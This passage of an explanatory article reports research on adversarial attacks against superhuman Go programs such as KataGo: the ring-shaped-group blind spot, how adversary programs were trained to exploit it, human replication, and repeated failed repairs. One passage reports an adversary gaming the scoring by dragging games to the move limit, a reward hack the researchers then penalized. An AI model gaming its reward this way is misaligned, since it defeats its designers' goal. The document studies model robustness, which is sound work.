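One corner stone is black in the left position and white in the right. The black stones in the right position are still connected, but they form a bent line with two ends. The black group has the same six liberties in both positions. White's inner stones remain surrounded because they touch the white corner stone only diagonally.

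Wu made many controlled changes of this kind to larger positions and watched KataGo's ownership predictions. The large error appeared when he added a connection that closed the ring, but not when the group surrounded enemy stones without linking back to itself. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the enemy stones inside.

A participant in the *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thread asked whether KataGo might mistake the inside of the ring for one big eye and overlook the enemy group living there. These tests count against that explanation, because the same mistake should also occur when the surrounding group doesn't quite close, and KataGo evaluated those positions correctly.

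The LessWrong user whose post started the other discussion doubted that the group's shape fully explained the problem, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that his theory predicts this. KataGo handles inside liberties well without a large ring and fails consistently with one, so the ring must be what matters.

Double counting should also make a ring look too safe regardless of who owns it. KataGo fails to defend its own rings, and it should also miss chances to kill an opponent's. One player reported in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that, in games against the adversary, KataGo started a complicated ko or played elsewhere when it could simply have killed the adversary's ring. Wu cautioned in the same thread that a network that hasn't learned a concept will make at least some errors in both directions.

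Wu also tested ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of DeepMind's method. All three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did, so the error is unlikely to be an accident of KataGo's own training. The liberty inputs neither cause the error nor fix it, because KataGo has them, Leela Zero does not, and both make the same mistake.

In some games that the adversary lost, Wang and colleagues found rings with one stone missing, and they think KataGo probably still treated these as closed. This may be because the ring's owner can usually fill an empty gap when necessary, whereas an enemy stone there would break the connection for good. A useful count would have to include loosely connected stones, so it might continue across the gap.

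### Layer 26

Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's internals to find where a ring makes a difference. They prepared three pairs of boards, each with a closed ring on one board and an open ring on the other. The first pair was artificial, the second came from a game a team member had played against KataGo, and the third was based on a game by the adversary. The boards in the second pair differed only in the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or any group's liberties or fate, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently.

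The researchers recorded the numbers that the June 2022 network computed at each layer for both boards. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels showed large differences across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in the artificial pair and, more faintly, in the third pair, where the ring was actually safe. As a control, the researchers changed a stone that did not affect the shape of an already broken ring, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

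They also compared nine versions of the network on one ring position. The two newest had trained on some games that started with rings on the board. These two differed little from the June 2022 network in the first eleven layers, then diverged noticeably from around layer 16 and sharply from layer 21 or 22. At layer 26, the newest version differed from the June 2022 network in the same channels that distinguished closed rings from open ones.

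This is good evidence that the network responds to the closing of the ring and not just to any changed stone. The response also appears late in the network, which fits Wu's account. By layer 26, information can have traveled about 50 points, enough to go around most rings. In Leela Zero, by comparison, the main signal about ladders formed within the first five blocks.

But the comparison doesn't show that anything in layer 26 counts liberties or eyes. The values in these channels changed sign with the player to move, and the differences covered the entire board, as one would expect from a channel that records which player is ahead. Such a channel would also differ between an open and a closed ring, because the network had already misjudged the closed one. Wang and colleagues say layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, since the versions begin to diverge earlier.

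A stronger test would be to swap the numbers in these channels between the two boards, as researchers did for the ladder channel in Leela Zero. If copying only these channels' values from the open ring to the closed one corrected the evaluation, the channels would be at least part of the cause. Repeating the swap at earlier layers could then show where the error begins.

### How certain the explanation is

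Wu was more than 70% confident that the main reason is the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples of rings, though he allowed that details of the explanation could be wrong. When RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what a network had generalised, Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" His evidence came mostly from changing positions and watching the network's output, along with a colleague's brief, unpublished look at its internal numbers.

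Closing a large ring clearly triggers the error, and different programs make the same error. A plausible explanation is that the network counts the same liberties or eyes again on each lap of the ring, but these tests did not observe the count itself. Finding a quantity inside the network that grows with each lap of a closed ring and stays constant in an open one would settle much of the question.

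*Adversarial policies in Go* later reported that a transformer-based program is also vulnerable to the ring attack, so the limited reach of a convolution can't be the whole cause. Double counting is still a possible explanation, because a transformer doesn't need to relay a count from neighbour to neighbour but could still learn to add up liberties without checking for repeats. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not have the same weakness.

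Looking for the count directly has proved difficult, and one group that studied a problem related to liberty counting around the time of Wu's proposal made little progress. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) takes another approach. It breaks the output of KataGo's value network into contributions from sets of stones, where a set contributes only if all its stones are present. Relatively few sets mattered, but most of those contained many stones, which makes them hard to interpret. A thin ring is also a set that needs all its stones, because removing any one opens it. Comparing the contributions on an open and a closed ring might therefore show whether KataGo's confidence depends on the complete ring or on smaller parts of it.

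## Games lost through ring-shaped groups

Wu estimated that a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason comes up by accident in fewer than one game in a thousand, and that top professional events produce a notable case only every few years. KataGo therefore rarely lost games by misjudging rings until Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that builds them in game after game.

### Training a program to beat only KataGo

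The method modified self-play by replacing one player with a frozen copy of KataGo, which learned nothing from the games. The adversary's network started with random weights and trained only on positions in which the adversary was to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The network was small, with 6 blocks and 96 channels, compared with KataGo's 40 and 256.

During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its only special access was to the output of KataGo's network, which it could run on any position. It couldn't read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

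Wang and colleagues also had to change the search. An ordinary search uses the program's own network to choose moves for both sides. An adversary that searched this way would give KataGo replies that avoid every danger the adversary's own network can detect, so it would never try a trap. In the modified search, the adversary's moves are still chosen with the usual formula, but KataGo's replies are drawn at random from KataGo's policy network, in proportion to the priors. If that network gives a careless move a prior of 90%, about nine in ten visits to the position continue with that move, and the search finds the moves that punish it.

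This predicts KataGo well when KataGo plays without search but underestimates it when it searches. The researchers also tried running a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, which is accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary trained against a series of increasingly strong opponents, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger one. It began with an early 6-block KataGo network playing without search and moved on whenever it was winning more than half its games. After ten older networks, it reached the one from June 2022. From then on the network stayed the same and KataGo's search roughly doubled at each step, up to 131,072 visits per move. All these opponents followed the rule against early passing that had stopped the previous adversary.

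Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo's network. That share may be a little high, since the researchers' figure for KataGo, 15,881 GPU-days, is a lower bound. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's number, but the late ones took much more computing because KataGo searched so deeply in them. A version from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

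The adversary settled on rings after about 270 million training steps, when it could already beat KataGo playing without search by other means. It did not consistently beat KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. Wang and colleagues think the early ring attacks worked poorly against search because the capture came too soon after KataGo's last chance to save its group. If KataGo can still save the group one move before the capture, even a modest search will find the rescue. The attacks that worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to leave at least three moves between that last chance and the capture.

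The weakest opponent, an early 6-block network, became harder to beat during part of this training. When it is far ahead, it tends to play safe by capturing loose stones that it could ignore. Some of these captures happen to save a large group, though the network probably hadn't detected that the group was in danger.

A team at DeepMind independently developed a similar method and used it against a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the method won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits, but nobody had tested that copy against people, and estimates of its strength range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman.

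### From a dead group to a dead ring

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur 6 dan on the team, analysed a typical game for *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. The adversary played White, and KataGo used 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening was poor. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began a small square group in the upper left, of a kind players normally regard as dead. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edge and let KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects this helped White later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

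Black's stones surrounded the small group and linked up into a ring. From move 74, White used the supposedly dead stones to start surrounding the ring from outside, which took more than a hundred moves. Black could have saved the ring at any point before move 189. Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves, but KataGo didn't play any of them. White won by 83.5 points.

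This simplified diagram shows a ring that White has trapped. Black is X, White is O, and White also holds everything outside the diagram.

```
 O O . O O O O . O
 O X X X X X X X O
 O X O O O O O X .
 O X O . O . O X O
 O X O O O O O X O
 O X X X X X X X O
 O O O O . O O O O
```

The white group in the middle has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. The black ring has no eyes and four liberties. White can fill them one at a time, and Black can't stop this. In real games, the inner group may be alive or may only have enough liberties to win the race, and the outer wall often has weak points that leave the ring a way out for a long time.

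The adversary can fill the liberties slowly with little risk, because KataGo keeps playing elsewhere. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change much more gradually.

Sometimes KataGo's estimate of its winning chances swings back and forth before the final drop. In another game on the same page, KataGo had 4,096 visits and was fighting a ko. Its estimate was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250 and more than 99% at move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and fell for the last time at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move. The search evidently found the danger in some positions and missed it in others.

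### Win rates from no search to ten million visits

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results against the network of June 2022. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no search | yes | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| no search | no | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 1,007 (95.7%) |
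| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |
| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 36 (72%) |

The rule against passing makes little difference, so the attack doesn't depend on some side effect of that patch. It doesn't depend on komi either. *Cyclic attack*, another page of the website, lists ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points. It lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points, as one would expect from a player that gives up most of the board to prepare a single capture.

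The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at a million visits and from about 58% to 84% at ten million, so the fall from 82% to 72% could easily be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is real. At ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel because the games would otherwise have taken too long, and this makes each visit somewhat less useful.

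These results predate KataGo's training on ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues found that even after that training, a new ring adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network with 65,536 visits.

### How far search helps

More search corrects some of these errors. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still win. With 5,000 visits KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

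But those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of that version's wins with 25 of the finished version's wins against ten million visits, and found that the finished version's traps were deeper. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version, and there were more plausible moves to examine.

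They then picked five random games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance in each. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion is about eight million times the estimated threshold for beating the best humans. (The test doesn't show how often a billion visits would fail in general, because it used only games that KataGo had already lost.)

The falling win rates may exaggerate how much search helps KataGo. The adversary plans as if KataGo had no search, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. In five of the nine games it lost to KataGo at a million visits, the adversary had trapped the ring and could have forced a win, but it made a mistake that let the ring escape. When the researchers reran those five positions and let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in every one. Two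 positions needed only ten simulated visits, and the hardest needed between 10,000 and 100,000. Deeper search might also lead KataGo to build fewer rings without judging them any better.

The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more may have made it slightly worse. More search by KataGo makes the attack harder, but no practical amount prevents it. At ten million visits per move, which took over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost most of its games to an adversary that searched very little.

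### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, so they were probably stronger than any human.

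The percentages look small, but a member of the team pointed out in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack, that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the top 250. The adversary won by the same method as before. In the two wins against Leela Zero that *Transfer* lists, the margins were 354.5 and 367.5 points. With a komi of 6.5, those are the largest margins possible on a full board, which means that the adversary ended up owning every point. (The researchers had switched off Leela Zero's option to resign.)

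The adversary did so much worse here partly because its search still simulated KataGo and so constantly mispredicted its actual opponent's replies. Its strategy was also closely fitted to one network, and it did less well even against some other versions of KataGo. Wu thought an adversary trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently, since both programs share the weakness.

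Ju and colleagues removed part of the difficulty by starting their test from positions that already contained a ring. They took 24 such openings from games between the adversary and KataGo, and had the adversary play 720 games against each of their two ten-block networks. It succeeded in 70.44% of the games against the convolutional network but only 23.91% against the one with three transformer blocks. Both networks are much weaker than KataGo, so these rates aren't comparable with those in the table. They suggest that transformer blocks help a program deal with an existing ring but don't make it immune. *Vision transformer*, also on the project's website, reports that ring attacks also work on Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

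### Pelrine gives nine stones

People have transferred the attack to other programs more successfully than the adversary has. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program then available on the server. *Human games* records that he captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

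Pelrine also won after giving the same program handicaps of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a professional would win almost every game against any opponent. Shin Jin-seo, by comparison, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in Seoul.

In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 141, but his wall had so many defects that the program could easily have made its group live or captured some of the surrounding stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group.

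KataGo and Leela Zero each lost a game to Pelrine while using 100,000 visits per move. By move 36 of the game against KataGo, he had a small group in the upper right for KataGo to surround. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that filling the last gap in the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Against Leela Zero with only 4,096 visits, he won 6 of 9 games, so the attack doesn't always work, even for a strong player.

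The LessWrong post describes the method step by step. The attacker builds a small group with barely enough room to live inside the program's area and lets the program surround it. The attacker then loosely surrounds that ring of stones, making sure it can't break out, and starts filling its liberties, even if an accurate count suggests that the attacker will lose the race, because the program will often play elsewhere. According to the post, most readers couldn't do this, since the attacker also has to handle the ordinary fighting along the way. Seeing that the ring is in danger takes much less skill than trapping it.

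One reader objected that it was misleading to say people could now beat the programs, because a computer had found the strategy at great expense. The post's author compared this to preparing for a chess match with a computer, after which the player still gets credit for the win. For judging KataGo, who gets the credit matters less than the fact that a person could learn the idea from game records and apply it in new positions, against programs the adversary had never played. A memorised sequence of moves wouldn't have worked against Leela Zero or in a nine-stone handicap game. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that many other Go enthusiasts have since beaten strong programs this way.

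### The adversary loses to beginners

The program that beats KataGo is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, won both his games against it, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team then let the public play it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

In these games the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, so it did not play at full strength. The researchers doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the strategy works poorly even against some versions of KataGo.

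The program that beats KataGo also loses to a novice, which rules out the possibility that it is simply a stronger Go player. It was trained with 14% as much computing as KataGo, so a more efficient training method could otherwise have explained its wins. The wins would then have shown only that KataGo falls short of perfect play, not that it has a particular weakness.

Ratings can't describe these results. KataGo's estimated rating is 4500 with 512 visits. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against it corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would put the adversary above 5100, well over a thousand points beyond any human. Yet novices beat the adversary, professionals beat novices, and KataGo beats professionals. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger. KataGo's rating is a good guide to how it will do against opponents who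 are trying to play well, but not against somebody who knows about ring-shaped groups.

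## Attempts to train the weakness away

Large rings hardly ever came up in KataGo's self-play, so in mid-December 2022 Wu changed its training to start about 0.08% of games with a ring attack already under way. The starting positions came from a hand-written set based on the adversary's strategy. Online players later found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

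The attack has already begun in such a game, so the game should often end with the capture of the ring, giving the value network the examples it lacked. Wu kept the share of these games small to protect KataGo's strength in normal play.

### The old adversary stops winning

The repair worked against the original adversary, whose win rate fell steadily over the next few months. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues found that the adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo's newest 60-block network with 32 visits per move. With even less search, the network lost only 119 of 2,050 games.

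This left open whether KataGo had learned to judge rings in general or only the kind that this adversary builds, so the researchers trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games with 100,000 visits (17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%). The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it built them slightly differently.

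The retraining took more computing for each percentage point of wins than the original attack had. Wang and colleagues therefore thought that, with much more training of this kind, KataGo might eventually take too much computing to exploit.

### More ring positions, and bigger rings

Tseng and colleagues tested that idea on later networks. By December 2023, KataGo had received about 3.3 times as much of this special training as it had by May 2023, and by May 2024 about 4.7 times as much. They trained a new ring adversary against each network, starting both times from the retrained 2023 adversary.

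The table shows the results. The last column gives the computing used to train each adversary, including the earlier versions it grew out of, as a percentage of the computing used to train KataGo's network. Tseng and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's training computing is higher than Wang and colleagues', so the original adversary's figure is 10% here instead of 14%.

| KataGo network | Ring adversary | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary | Adversary's share of KataGo's computing |
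| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 (before the repair) | original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "continuous" | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "continuous" | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | "big" | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "big" | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The continuous adversary got its name because the researchers kept switching its opponent to KataGo's latest network over several months. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had closed off many other possibilities, so an adversary had to specialise to win reliably.

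In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. This drop was faster than in the first repair, which had taken several hundred million training steps.

The researchers then trained the big adversary, named after its large, oblong rings. This took 293 GPU-days beyond the training of the 2023 adversary, about a quarter of what the continuous adversary had needed and less than 1% of the computing used to train the network that the big adversary beat. The researchers stopped while its win rate was still rising, because games against deeper searches had begun to require a lot of computing.

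The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rise as KataGo gets more ring training, but this doesn't mean KataGo was getting worse, because each row has a different adversary. The researchers think the continuous adversary may have been unlucky and settled on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. The big adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the adversary trained against that network did. KataGo had therefore probably been weak against the large oblong ring all along.

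Pelrine tried to copy both attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The continuous adversary's method was the hardest he attempted. He needed more than 20 games to win once against KataGo at 512 visits, and in that win the last threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have hidden the danger. The big ring was much easier, and he won on the third attempt with KataGo using 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was making the group inside the ring large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it.

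### The gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues also wanted to know whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network, where it learned a different trick.

The small corner below illustrates it. Black (X) is the adversary, White (O) is KataGo, and it is White's turn.

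```
   A B C D
 2 X X O O
 1 . O . O
```

If White plays C1, the stone at B1 is connected to the others and Black has no eye in this corner. Playing A1 is a mistake because the two white stones at A1 and B1 then have only one liberty, C1, and Black can capture both by playing there.

Black's new stone at C1 is now in atari, but White can't recapture it immediately by playing B1. That would repeat the board position from before White played A1, which the superko rule forbids. White has to play somewhere else first, and Black then connects at B1, which leaves a black eye at A1. If the black group has another eye elsewhere, it is alive again.

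Players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". In the adversary's games, the revived group was big enough to decide the result. The trick depends on which version of the superko rule is used. If the rule forbids repeating a position only when the same player is to move, White may recapture, because it was White's turn before the gift and would be Black's turn after the recapture. But White would still gain nothing, since the three moves together amount to a pass.

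The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves that superko currently forbids. But that input may not help when KataGo evaluates the gift, because the recapture is still two moves away and isn't marked yet.

The gift adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo playing with 512 visits, eight times the estimated threshold for superhuman play. The adversary had used 6% as much compute as KataGo. Its win rate fell sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,024 visits.

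Pelrine's attempts to copy the trick suggest why. KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but must not search the corner long enough to find what happens after the capture. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. Otherwise, it predicts that Black will continue in the corner and is more likely to find the problem. Pelrine could set this up when KataGo used a single visit, but all his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

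The ring attack gets around deeper search by delaying the capture. The gift attack can't do this, because the damage follows the mistake after a small, fixed number of moves. The gift is therefore a milder error, and it is hardly a blind spot for KataGo with a large search.

The attack was also easy to defend against. After Wu added positions from it to the training data in February 2024, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. It had never won against the June 2022 network either, even at 4 visits. But when Wu tested older networks on positions from the adversary's games, they also misjudged those positions. The error was probably old, and the adversary had only learned how to lead one network into it.

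Partway through training, this adversary learned to drag games out with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, perhaps because the score at that point looked better than the real result would have been. At one stage, 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers reduced the share to 22% by counting these games as losses, and then to zero by penalizing them more heavily than any normal loss.

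### Nine rounds of attack and defence

One objection to the tests so far is that KataGo's repair was very mild. It involved at most a few tenths of a percent of games, and Wu still cared mainly about ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a much heavier version, starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary.

The training ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo first trained against a frozen adversary. It played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its strength at normal Go. When its win rate stopped improving, KataGo was frozen and the adversary trained to beat the new version.

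KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary, winning more than 95% of the games with 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd against an opponent that otherwise plays so badly. It could also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games remained in its training data.

The defence didn't work against the next adversary. After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained one last adversary, which won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. In total, training this adversary took 26% as much computing as training the network it beat.

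All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the details changed from round to round. The first built a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large one. Later adversaries put the inner group at the edge of their own territory and let KataGo come in and cut it off, or built it around one or more kos. The last used a diamond of four stones. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo seems to have learned them more or less separately.

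The last adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. Both networks still had the same weakness, even though their repairs were quite different.

The researchers also tried attacking the final network without using the intermediate versions, as an outsider would have to. They started from the early version of the adversary that had beaten KataGo by leaving large groups short of liberties. The new adversary also learned to attack rings, but it still left many of its own stones in atari, so they called it the atari adversary.

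Its trap uses a normally strong shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap:

```
 X X
 . .
 X X
```

If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points in a bamboo joint, the owner plays on the other and the pairs stay connected. The atari adversary gets KataGo to build a ring that contains several of these joints, then surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo connects, as one normally should, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose stones in atari.

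This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits after less than 5% as much training as KataGo. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%. Another adversary, which started from the finished original and began its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. (Its passes worked for it as Black only because a KataGo setting kept KataGo from passing in reply and winning on komi.)

The drop between 512 and 4,096 visits probably reflects some progress for the defence, since the original adversary beat the unrepaired network at high visits without much trouble. But it doesn't show that the network was safe with more search. The adversary from the ninth round had also trained only against searches of up to 512 visits, and it still won 42% of games at 65,536. Training is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly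 found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The defence made the network somewhat weaker. With 4,096 visits each, the original June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended one. The defended network was still far stronger than any human.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train KataGo. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack 1,195, although the researchers think a better schedule would have saved 420 of those. Training away a known attack therefore takes little compute. The method is limited by the difficulty of finding enough different attacks, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to produce them might yet make it work.

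### A transformer trained without KataGo's games

Both repairs kept KataGo's convolutional network. If the ring error came from the way such a network passes information between neighbouring points, a different kind of network might avoid it without special training.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, and kept the same inputs and outputs. The vision transformer divides the board into squares of two by two points. They trained the network from scratch on its own games, without any of KataGo's special starting positions, and enlarged it from 4 layers to 8 and then 16.

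The whole training took only 563 GPU-days, so the resulting program was much weaker than KataGo. It needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans, while KataGo needs about 64. With 65,536 visits it reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other to Ryan Li, who played the Flying Dagger, the opening that KataGo had needed special training to handle.

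The original ring adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out.

The transformer misjudged a closed ring even on an 11×11 board. The researchers built this smaller position to test whether 16 layers are too few to judge a large ring, however much of the board each layer covers. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers changed one stone to open the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. More search helped in this case, and with 2,048 visits the estimate for the closed ring fell to 6.5%.

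For comparison, the researchers also trained a ten-block convolutional network in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited wasn't specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to rings early in training, and the weakness showed no sign of going away as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean transformers are slightly more resistant.

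That is a smaller advantage than Ju and colleagues found for their mixed network when they started games from ready-made rings. The two tests differ because Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. This matters because a network can handle the existing rings better and still lose to an opponent that looks for new ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and think self-play is a more likely one.

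### Three tests of robustness

Tseng and colleagues judged their programs by three standards. All the defended programs failed the first, human-robustness, because they lost through blunders that an amateur would have avoided. In the typical ring games, an amateur could have taken over and captured the small group inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring. The inner group is easy to capture because it has few liberties and no way to get more. Against the gift attack, a player only has to keep the two stones.

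The second standard is the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games against a program with a fixed amount of search, without searching more than the program does. For a share of one half, this amount cannot exceed the computing used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program wins half its games against the original.

Experiments can only give an upper limit on the computing needed to beat a program, since somebody might find an attack that needs less. For KataGo's May 2024 network, the limit is 9% of the computing used to train it, even at 65,536 visits. The network from the nine rounds did better, with a limit of 26% at 4,096 visits, and no adversary has yet beaten it in half the games at 65,536 visits. The researchers set no exact pass mark, but they wanted a program that a small amount of computing couldn't reliably beat, and at 512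 visits less than 5% was enough against the nine-round network.

The transformer's result is harder to interpret. Training its adversary took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. The additional training used about 73% as much computing as the transformer's training, which had used relatively little.

The third standard is whether a program can correct its errors by searching longer. The researchers measured how fast each program's win rate rose with more visits, both against an adversary and against a copy of itself whose visits stayed fixed. A program that needs more visits to beat the adversary than to beat its copy is not using the extra search well. All the defended programs fell short of this standard against the strongest ring adversaries, but they did reasonably well against the gift and atari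 adversaries.

### Rings in 2025 and 2026

The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a good deal since. That month the project began releasing larger 28-block networks, which Tseng and colleagues left out because running them would have required updating their modified version of KataGo. According to KataGo's training site, two strong networks of spring 2026 came from outside contributors. One, a 28-block network released in March, was trained mostly on KataGo's public training data. That data includes the games that start from rings, so this network has probably had much the same corrective training as KataGo's own networks.

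In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions, and KataGo still misjudges some large rings with an unusual combination of features.

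Wu's explanation is that there are too many combinations to cover with examples. Even an ordinary race between two groups depends on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes, and whether there is a ko. Some races involve three or four groups, and a ring complicates all of these further. People usually learn the idea from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every combination. The nine rounds of attack and defence fit this explanation well, since each new kind of inner group gave KataGo trouble again.

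In the same interview, Wu gave an example of a rule that works for ordinary groups but fails on rings. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but a two-headed dragon lives with eyes that look false by this rule. Wu had earlier put more weight on double counting. The two explanations are compatible, but he said people still aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

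Go players seem to think the simple attacks no longer work. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse a month after Shin Jin-seo's match in Seoul. Morse said that the ring weakness had played no part in Shin's wins, that the most obvious ring attacks were "sort of patched", and that anyone who tried them now would fail. Morse also believed that many other exploitable patterns exist, most of them harder for people to understand.

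This is an informed opinion rather than a test result. It is probably right about the original attack, but doubtful for less familiar rings. KataGo's December 2023 network had already learned to beat the original adversary, yet Pelrine needed only three tries to beat the network with a larger ring.

The transformers that KataGo released in summer 2026 are the biggest unknown. There doesn't seem to be any published test of how they judge rings, or any adversary trained against them. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced about a week after the release that its servers had switched to the strongest one, so many players now rely on it for analysis.

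The experiment by Tseng and colleagues is only a partial guide, because their transformer was small and had not been trained on KataGo's ring positions. KataGo's transformers are much stronger and have presumably been trained on those positions, so they should handle familiar rings well. A newly trained adversary would probably still find some rings that they misjudge, as has happened with every defended network tested so far. An easy first check would be to play the big adversary and the one from the ninth round against a 2026 transformer without retraining either adversary.

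## Why the errors survive large gains in strength

KataGo became much stronger while it still had the ring error. According to figures from Wang and colleagues, the June 2022 network, using 512 visits, was rated about 940 points higher than a network using 1,600 visits that was similar to the best one in Wu's original paper. A lead of that size means winning more than 99 games out of 100. But the ring attack that beat the 2022 network also worked well against a 20-block network from much earlier in KataGo's training.

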